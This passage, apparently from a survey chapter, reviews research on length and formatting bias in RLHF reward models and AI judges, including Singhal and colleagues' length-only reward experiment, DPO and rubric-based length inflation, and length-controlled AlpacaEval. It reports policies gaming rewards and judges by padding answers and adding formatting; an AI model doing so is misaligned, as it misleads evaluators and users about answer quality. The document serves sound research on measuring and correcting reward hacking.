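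Reward models commonly favoured longer answers in 2023, but not all reward models do. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that an older reward model favours verbose answers, while several newer ones penalize them.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

If reward models use length as a shortcut because it is common and easy to detect, they should use other surface features in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by collecting answers that contained a particular kind of formatting and removing only the formatting, which produced 200 pairs for each kind. A reward model unaffected by formatting should choose each version about half the time.

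Formatting strongly affected the scores of most of the models tested. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, scored the version with bold text higher 95.5% of the time and the version with a list higher 68.5% of the time, but scored the version with emojis higher only 15% of the time. Another model based on Llama 3 scored the bold version higher 97% of the time and the emoji version higher 70.5% of the time. Formatting biases thus varied between reward models even more than the reliance on length did, and they sometimes ran in opposite directions.

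Zhang and colleagues then measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They started from a public dataset, deleted every example that contained the format, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always beat the unformatted version of the same answer, and trained again.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
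|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Seven pairs in a thousand were enough to turn a mild preference for bold text into a strong one, and for lists most of the change came with the first one or two pairs in a thousand. The arithmetic of the WebGPT case helps explain why. If responses with a feature win 55.7% of their pairs, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.23, but if they win every pair, no finite gap is large enough, so each further pass through the data widens it. The added pairs also differed only in format, and the deletions had removed any example that might have counted against that format.

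Ordinary preference data is messier, so these percentages are not a forecast of what a few careless labels would do. Developers can also remove bold text from the data by deleting every answer that contains it, but they can't do the same for length because every answer has one. Even after the deletions, the reward model slightly favored bold text, possibly because it was built on a version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of bold text in its own answers.

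Natural data can produce the same kind of result. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of both the winning and the losing replies in their dialogue data were lists, so the labels had no visible bias toward lists. After RLHF, most of their policies wrote about half their answers as lists. They suggested that training had led the policies to produce replies very unlike the labelled examples, and that all the reward models made the same mistake in scoring them.

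Jargon is a closer parallel to length. In a sample of the data behind the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, about as slight a tilt as WebGPT's toward length. On the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference, the reward models' scores went against the majority human choice more than half the time.

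## How much of the RLHF gain was length

A reward model that scores long answers too highly makes a policy's answers longer only if a developer trains the policy on those scores. How much longer they become depends on how steeply the score rises with length, how much the SFT model's answers vary in length, and how strong the KL penalty is.

### From a score to a habit

For a given prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward after the penalty:

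$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

The ideal policy's reweighting of the SFT model, in the standard form that Lamparth and colleagues use, is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the SFT model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. No policy does better than $\pi^*$ because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where only the KL divergence depends on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

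The average length $L$ of the ideal policy's answers follows directly. Each SFT answer counts in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, so the change in average length is a covariance under the SFT model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{SFT}}[L] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, e^{r/\beta})}{Z(x)} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, r)}{\beta}$$

The equality is Shapira and colleagues' theorem applied to length. The approximation replaces $e^{r/\beta}$ with $1 + r/\beta$, which works when scores vary little compared with $\beta$.

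Suppose the lengths of the SFT model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and each extra token adds 0.01 to the score. The covariance between length and score is then $0.01 \times 50^2 = 25$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the average answer gets $25/0.5 = 50$ tokens longer, and halving $\beta$ would double that increase. Since 50 tokens is one standard deviation, the new average is longer than about 84% of the SFT model's answers if their lengths are normally distributed.

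The formula also suggests why length can change much more than accuracy. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change in a yes-or-no feature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting model shows it. If a long answer earns one point more than a short one, a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ideal policy raises the share of long answers from 50% in the SFT model to 88%, but the share of correct answers from 2% to 13%. Answers vary in length on almost every prompt, but a small model may hardly ever answer a hard question correctly.

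If the covariance is negative, answers should get shorter. Experiments in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) fit this. The researchers trained policies on scores from a frozen model that favoured short answers, and varied how strongly they corrected those scores for length. Without correction, answers became 35.2% shorter. With the weakest correction they became 4.2% shorter, and with the two stronger ones they became 12.8% and 33.6% longer.

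### Answers before and after training

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on SFT versions of Llama-7B, using the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models. They then collected answers to 500 new prompts for each task.

| Task | Average length before PPO | Average length after PPO | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 130% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 27% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 59% |

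The small increase in length on Stack is misleading because the researchers cut off every test answer at about 256 tokens. The Stack policy hit that limit nearly every time, and its answers would probably have grown longer without it. Training limited WebGPT answers to 156 tokens, but when the researchers raised the limit for testing, the policy's answers averaged 230 tokens, longer than any it had been rewarded for.

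The covariance formula fits these runs only loosely. It predicts that tripling the KL penalty cuts length growth to about a third. On WebGPT, tripling it cut the growth from 130 tokens to 20, while on RLCD it made almost no difference. The runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps, so the policies may have been far from the ideal one.

### Reward gains at equal length

Longer answers and higher rewards could rise together without one causing the other. To separate them, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and asked how much the reward had risen within each bucket. They called the result "weighted reward gain" in 2023 and later renamed it *non-length reward gain*:

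$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left( \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{SFT}} \right)$$

Here $\bar{r}_b$ is a model's average reward in bucket $b$, and $n_b/n$ is the share of all answers, from both models combined, that fall in that bucket. An invented example with two buckets shows how it works:

| Bucket | Share of SFT answers | Their average reward | Share of PPO answers | Their average reward |
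|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 0.0 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Long | 20% | 1.0 | 80% | 1.1 |

The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. A PPO answer scores only 0.1 more than an SFT answer in the same length bucket, so 14% of the gain is not due to length. The other 0.6 comes from moving 60% of the answers into the bucket where rewards are one point higher.

The real figures were as follows. (The shares differ slightly from what the rounded gains would give.)

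| Task | Total reward gain | Gain within buckets | Share within buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer. Stack was the exception, and Singhal and colleagues gave two reasons. Technical questions may require skills that have little to do with length, and Stack answers were already so close to the length limit that the policy had little room to raise the reward by lengthening them. If the limit was the main reason, a higher one might have made the Stack results more like those of the other tasks.

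However, the remaining 98% on WebGPT includes useful additions as well as padding. When a policy learns to add a missing explanation, its answer moves into a longer bucket, and the calculation counts the improvement as an effect of length. For instance, the WebGPT policy's answer to the magnet question became correct as well as longer. Comparing buckets can't show whether the correction or the added length earned the extra reward. The measure also relies on the reward model's scores, which are weak evidence of quality if the reward model overvalues length.

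### A reward that only counted tokens

The most striking experiment in the study removed the reward model. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens in an answer:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N} - 1 \right|$$

The reward peaked at 1 when the answer was $N$ tokens long and fell steadily on either side. The target $N$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Nonsense of the right length would earn the full reward, so only the KL penalty pushed the policy to keep its answers sensible.

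The researchers measured each resulting policy's win rate over the SFT model, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's answer. The judges were a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. Each cell below gives the average length and the win rate.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
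| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

With 500 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about four points up or down, so the length-only reward did as well as the trained reward models against the SFT model on all three tasks. In direct comparisons with the policies trained on those reward models, the length-only policy won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. Only the Stack result is outside the margin of chance, so the policy trained with the Stack reward model did learn something besides length, which fits its larger gain within length buckets.

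The WebGPT results don't support the idea that the judges simply preferred longer answers. The length-only policy won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers raised the average to 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. The ordinary PPO policy's answers were almost twice as long as the length-only policy's, with no detectable improvement in win rate in these tests. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty raised the average length from 98 to 163 tokens and lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%.

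Training on length alone must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggested that the learning dynamics of RLHF may be beneficial, but they did not identify what had improved. Part of the explanation may be that the longest of eight random answers, used for comparison, is often one that rambled, while a policy can raise its average length by writing fewer answers that stop too early. The Stack results hint at this. The target of 200 tokens was slightly below the SFT model's average of 203, yet the answers grew to 252. A 100-token answer would score only 0.5, while a 216-token answer, the longest allowed in training, would score 0.92, so a policy could score well just by never stopping early.

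The experiment is strong evidence that, at least outside Stack, the policy learned little from these reward models that it wouldn't have learned from a reward based only on token count. It is much weaker evidence that the better answers were better only because they were longer. The judges may also have favored longer answers, which would have raised the score of every method in the table, but that can't explain why longer answers sometimes did worse.

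### What was public in 2023

Singhal and colleagues published the study in October 2023 and revised it in July 2024. The original version already reported the growth in length and the small gains within length buckets. Its abstract also stated that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of the improvement over the SFT model.

The paper's framing changed more than its results between the 2023 version and the 2024 revision. The 2023 abstract described length as a significant factor in RLHF's reported improvements "in these settings", while the revised abstract described it as a significant factor "much more than previously thought". The original conclusion stated that the findings did not necessarily invalidate RLHF's potential, and presented length as a way of studying where RLHF succeeds and fails. The revised conclusion questioned the improvements from PPO, reward models' ability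 to learn from preferences, and the evaluations that had missed the problem.

In one of the experiments added in the revision, a policy trained on the harmlessness reward model, whose scores tended to fall with length, did not write longer answers. This fits the covariance formula and suggests that the growth in length elsewhere was not a side effect of PPO itself.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of small models. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. This may have limited what the policies could learn besides writing more. No people judged the final answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that Meta had used far more preference data and a more sophisticated procedure for Llama 2, and that their findings might not apply to it or to larger closed models. The study shows how much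 of the gain *could* come from length in a typical open-source setup of 2023, but it doesn't give a figure for ChatGPT.

### Length growth without a separate reward model

By early 2024 many open-source developers had replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It works by turning the formula for the ideal policy around to solve for the reward:

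$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The remaining terms, called *implicit rewards*, depend only on how likely the policy and the SFT model are to give each answer. DPO adjusts the policy to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under these rewards.

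Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO did not get rid of the length problem. They fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. In the 2024 revision of the Llama-7B study, DPO also lengthened answers on all three tasks, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD.

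A rough calculation shows that a gap of four tokens between preferred and rejected answers could be enough to double the length of a policy's answers. When differences in reward are small, preferred answers are longer than rejected ones by an average of about $\mathrm{Cov}(L, r)$. The ideal policy's answers should therefore lengthen by about that gap divided by $\beta$. For the dialogue data, the gap is 3.9 tokens. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the lowest value that Park and colleagues tried, this gives 78 extra tokens, enough to double the average length. The estimate assumes that the pairs resemble the SFT model's own answers, so it is good only for the order of magnitude.

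Park and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that DPO's implicit reward is unreliable on answers unlike those in the preference data. On the original preference pairs, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). Some of that correlation may be automatic, however, because the implicit reward sums a log ratio over all the tokens in an answer. That ratio is positive on average for tokens the policy produces, so its longer answers tend to get higher totals. Both explanations could be partly right.

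In one dialogue run, answers had nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of training, and the win rate as judged by GPT-4 had already peaked. After that, only the length and the distance from the SFT model kept rising. Park and colleagues suspected that the early improvement came largely from GPT-4's preference for longer answers, and that the model then failed to learn subtler qualities.

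### Rubrics and newer models

Answers still grow longer under newer algorithms. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, increased its average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. But a modified reward raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens to the average answer, so this improvement did not depend on length.

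Developers have also begun to replace a single learned score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A medical rubric might give credit for naming three symptoms of a disease. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This avoids one source of length bias, because the reward no longer comes from a model trained to predict raters' choices.

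In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical questions with a strong verifier, and its average answer still grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The paper identifies the rubrics as the likely cause. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A model can meet more of the first kind by adding material, and it loses little reward if some of that material is wrong or irrelevant. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the first kind tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting the criteria against errors and unwanted content had no relation to length.

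Three leading models then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained policy's answer on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 less concise and 0.85 less accurate.

That reversal partly reflects the judges' instructions. In the comparison without a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to look out for padding, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The study ran each configuration only once, and its evidence about the rubrics is correlational. Still, the drop in accuracy reflects more than taste about length.

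A stronger verifier reduced the growth in answer length but did not stop it. Medical answers became 2.8 times as long with the strong verifier and 4.1 times as long with a weaker one, which often gave credit for criteria an answer had not met. Science answers became 1.6 times as long with the strong verifier and 2.4 times as long with the weaker one. The policy trained with the strong verifier also improved from 0.21 to 0.32 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. But about three quarters of the weight in those rubrics is also given for what an answer contains, so HealthBench may share some of the same bias.

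## How AI judges favoured longer answers

A benchmark can't expose a fault in training if it rewards the same thing the training did. In 2023 this concern applied to much more than rubrics, because developers had begun to measure chat models with *AI judges*, language models that score an answer or choose the better of two. Singhal and colleagues' win rates came from such judges.

Win rates are as ambiguous as reward scores. If a policy changes only by padding every answer, a judge that gives the longer answer an extra half point on the Bradley-Terry scale will prefer the new answers 62% of the time. An improvement in accuracy that added half a point would produce the same win rate.

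A judge's bias can also get into training, because some developers save money by using a language model instead of human raters to choose between answers. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues paid about $0.05 per AI judgment, compared with an estimated $0.75 for a human one (*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, 2023). If the model is biased towards longer answers, the preference data will be too.

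### A list repeated in other words

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made much of the early case for AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people's choices matched one another. They expected models like GPT-4 to be good stand-ins for people partly because developers often train them with RLHF. But that training may also have taught the models the raters' preference for longer answers, and a bias shared by judge and raters raises their agreement.

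Zheng and colleagues tested for *verbosity bias*, the term for length bias in work on AI judges. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that covered everything twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

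Those percentages represent 21 of 23 answers for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and two of 23 for GPT-4. With so few answers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99% for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and from 1% to 28% for GPT-4, but the gap between GPT-4 and the other two is still far too large to be due to chance.

The test's main strength is that the padded answers are clearly no more informative than the originals. The judges also always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they weren't choosing at random. But no people rated the padded answers, and chat models rarely pad by giving the same list twice. A judge could catch such obvious repetition and still overrate ordinary answers for being wordy.

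### Ordinary answers and human labels

Saito and colleagues looked at ordinary answers four months later. They had a small open model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts: a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. They then used GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers recorded a draw unless it chose the same answer both times.

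GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer on all three prompts, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers picked creative prompts because answers to other kinds varied too little in length and GPT-4 was poor at judging them, so the result may not apply to factual questions. They also acknowledged that Vicuna's longer answers might have been better.

Researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 which of two replies in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset was more helpful, and compared their answers with the human choices. The models usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply, but agreement was much lower when people had chosen the shorter one, because the models often still picked the longer.

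Their bias metric is the difference between two error rates, where an error means disagreeing with the human label:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

Here is how it works on invented counts for 200 pairs:

| People's choice | Pairs | Judge agrees | Judge disagrees | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 120 | 108 | 12 | 10% |
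| Shorter answer | 80 | 44 | 36 | 45% |

The bias is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. This judge agrees with people on 76% of the pairs, but it picks the longer answer in 72% of them (144 of 200), compared with 60% for people. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score 1, one that always chose the shorter would score −1, and one that matched every human label would score 0.

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4 had seemed almost immune to crude padding in Zheng's test with repeated lists, but it evidently still wasn't neutral about length.

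The metric treats human labels as correct, so mistakes in those labels can contribute to a positive score. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, the judge always identifies the better answer, and people choose the wrong one 20% of the time, regardless of length. The judge then disagrees with 27% of the labels that favour the shorter answer but only 14% of those that favour the longer one. Its bias score is 0.13, although it has no length bias. Saito and colleagues used human labels as the standard because a judge that replaces raters only needs to make the choices they would. They also pointed out that the metric ignores the size of the length difference.

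### What the judges did to rankings

A preference for length matters more when it changes which model looks best. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained versions of LLaMA on a dozen public datasets and compared them on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4, the judge, chose between each model's answer and one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Among the 13-billion-parameter versions, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a model's answers.

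Four of the datasets show how much GPT-4's verdicts could differ from the results of other tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GSM is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Training dataset | Average length of its answers | GPT-4 win rate | MMLU | GSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 31 tokens | 3.2% | 50.6% | 20.0% |
| CoT | 53 tokens | 6.0% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
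| Open Assistant 1 | 213 tokens | 58.1% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
| ShareGPT | 358 tokens | 70.5% | 49.3% | 27.0% |

The model trained on Flan V2 scored slightly higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, than the one trained on ShareGPT, yet it almost never beat Davinci-003. Some of those defeats were probably fair, since a model that has learned to reply in a few words will do badly when someone asks for a travel plan. Wang and colleagues did not believe that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, and a correlation between model averages can't show how GPT-4 chose between two answers. The number of different tokens is also an imperfect measure of length, since repeating a list makes an answer longer but adds few new tokens.

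The available human ratings mostly agreed with GPT-4's, with one notable exception. GPT-4 gave a seven-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT outputs a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data (43.4%). Human experts found the larger model's answers acceptable more often, counting an answer as acceptable only if it met the request without significant errors or repetition.

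### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people showed similar biases on the data they analysed. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, model developers had a reason to exploit the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easy this was by adding one sentence to the prompt that asked the model either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible. By then GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. Each table cell gives the original win rate, then the win rate after the length correction the paper proposed.

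| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9%, corrected to 41.9% | 9.4%, corrected to 21.6% | 9.2%, corrected to 18.2% |
| Ordinary | 50.0%, unchanged | 15.8%, corrected to 30.2% | 15.7%, corrected to 25.3% |
| Detailed | 64.3%, corrected to 51.6% | 23.2%, corrected to 33.8% | 24.4%, corrected to 30.3% |

With the detailed prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat those it gave under the ordinary prompt 64.3% of the time. Claude 2.1 was level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 under the ordinary prompt, but would have moved well ahead if Claude's developers had asked for detail and GPT-4's had not.

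The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, much as LMSYS later did with human votes. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left( (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \right)$$

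The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strength. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight that length carries for this pair of models. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, since a model may be relatively good at coding and poor at poetry. The tanh function makes each extra bit of length count for less, so a difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a difference of two gives 0.96.

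After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero, left the other terms unchanged, and averaged the predicted chance of winning over the 805 instructions. Suppose $\phi$ is 1 and a model wins half the time on an instruction where its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Length contributes 0.76, so the other terms must add up to −0.76. Removing the length term lowers the predicted chance of winning to 32%.

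The correction moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places on the March 2024 leaderboard and Mistral Large up 10. Several open models tuned on preferences fell. One of them, built on Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model, dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers were on average more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 GPT-4, which overtook it. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias, though it doesn't show that anyone did so on purpose, since training on a reward that favours length would have had the same effect.

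The corrected ranking also came closer to Chatbot Arena's, as the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena's voters also favour long answers, so if GPT-4 Turbo had favoured them to the same degree, removing the effect of length should have made the match worse. The improvement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than the voters did. The evidence is modest, because a difference this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time.

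Like other corrections for length, this one can raise the scores of answers that are short only because content is missing. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi$ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. Less drastic changes also affected the corrected rate somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long the researchers told it to make its answers.

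### Judges since 2025

By 2025, AI judges no longer shared a single length bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges in tests run between April and June 2025. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded one, averaging 178, that was meant to add no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Another 25 pairs compared a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, so that the longer one was more complete.

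| Judge | Bias on expanded answers, simple prompt | Bias with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning | Chose the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

The last column tells us little about the judges that favoured the expanded answers, because a judge that only measured length would also choose every complete answer. It is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which rewarded useful length but not filler when given the simple prompt.

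With 50 pairs, chance can shift a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's preference for shorter answers may not be real. The expansions were also uneven. In 16 of the pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored these by actual length. The effect of the prompt is harder to dismiss, because both GPT-4o and Claude moved toward longer answers when they had to reason through a rubric. For Claude, the same procedure raised agreement with human labels on a separate benchmark from 58.0% to 69.5%. A change that makes a judge agree with people more can apparently also make it favour length more.

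In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and got a very different result. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with expert human votes, the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length was never above 0.011. For Llama 3.3 70B, which had the largest bias in Soumik's test, it was 0.001. Quality and length both vary in the MT-Bench pairs, while Soumik tried to hold the content fixed, so a judge could show a bias in one test and not in the other. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and one measure of length, and they warned against concluding that verbosity bias was solved.

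The newest judges seem to penalise padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. It padded one answer at a time and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt again. Padding the less clear answer changed 16 more verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but no more than three for any of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Padding the clearer answer changed between 10 and 19 more verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges.

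If the researchers had padded only the worse answers, as the benchmark they built on does, the 2026 judges would have looked almost indifferent to length. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, so by that standard their penalty for padded answers is also a bias. But padding makes an answer less clear, and the two answers being compared differed mainly in clarity, so some of the changed verdicts may have been right.

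Judges that many developers still use show the older pattern. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, when people called a tie but a judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers more than people did by the widest margins, 11.3 and 9.9 points. Two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them slightly less than people did. This may reflect poor judgment, because a judge that often chooses at random will show little preference for length. Leaving out the three judges with the lowest validity raised the average bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

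## What happened when length was corrected

Removing a reward model's preference for long answers should make a policy's answers shorter and no worse if the preference is pure bias, but some answers should get worse if length was also a proxy for useful detail. Researchers have tried to correct for length by changing PPO, the preference data and the reward models, and have seen both outcomes, sometimes from the same method on different datasets.

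### Holding length down during PPO

Singhal and colleagues began by leaving their reward models alone and changing PPO in four ways. They tripled the KL penalty. They rescaled the rewards, subtracting a running average of recent scores and dividing by their standard deviation. They dropped answers more than 24 tokens longer than the SFT model's average, putting other answers from the same batch in their place. And they added a length penalty:

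$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $N$ is roughly the average length of the SFT model's answers, and $\sigma$ is a running standard deviation of the scores. An answer of length $2N$ therefore loses one standard deviation of reward.

Each cell below gives the average answer length and the win rate against ordinary PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

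| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Tripled KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Long answers dropped | 127 tokens, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| SFT model, no PPO | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |

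The clearest evidence of wasted length comes from WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards cut the average answer by about 100 tokens, and the AI judges rated the shorter answers about as highly. Those 100 tokens had added 0.30 points to the reward model's score.

The losses elsewhere are harder to interpret. On RLCD, the policy with the tripled KL penalty wrote answers as long as ordinary PPO's and still lost 57% of the comparisons, so brevity can't explain the losses. The stronger penalty probably also limited useful changes.

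The failed runs suggest that the policies had trouble raising their reward without writing longer answers, although strict penalties can also make training unstable. Even the successful runs produced longer answers than the SFT model. The constraints also didn't lead the policies to improve other qualities. With the tripled KL penalty, the reward gain among WebGPT answers of similar length was 0.03 points, compared with 0.02 under ordinary PPO.

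### Changing the preference data

Changes to PPO didn't stop the policies from producing longer answers, so Singhal and colleagues turned to the reward models and their training data. Their most direct correction was to balance the data by length. For each size of length gap, they deleted pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost.

They also tried adding random pairs to the training data, a method they had not designed with length in mind. They took an answer that had lost its original comparison and labelled it the winner over an answer to a different prompt. To get these pairs right, a reward model has to check whether the answer fits the question. In a third experiment, they trained on about half the pairs, selected by how confident an earlier reward model had been about them.

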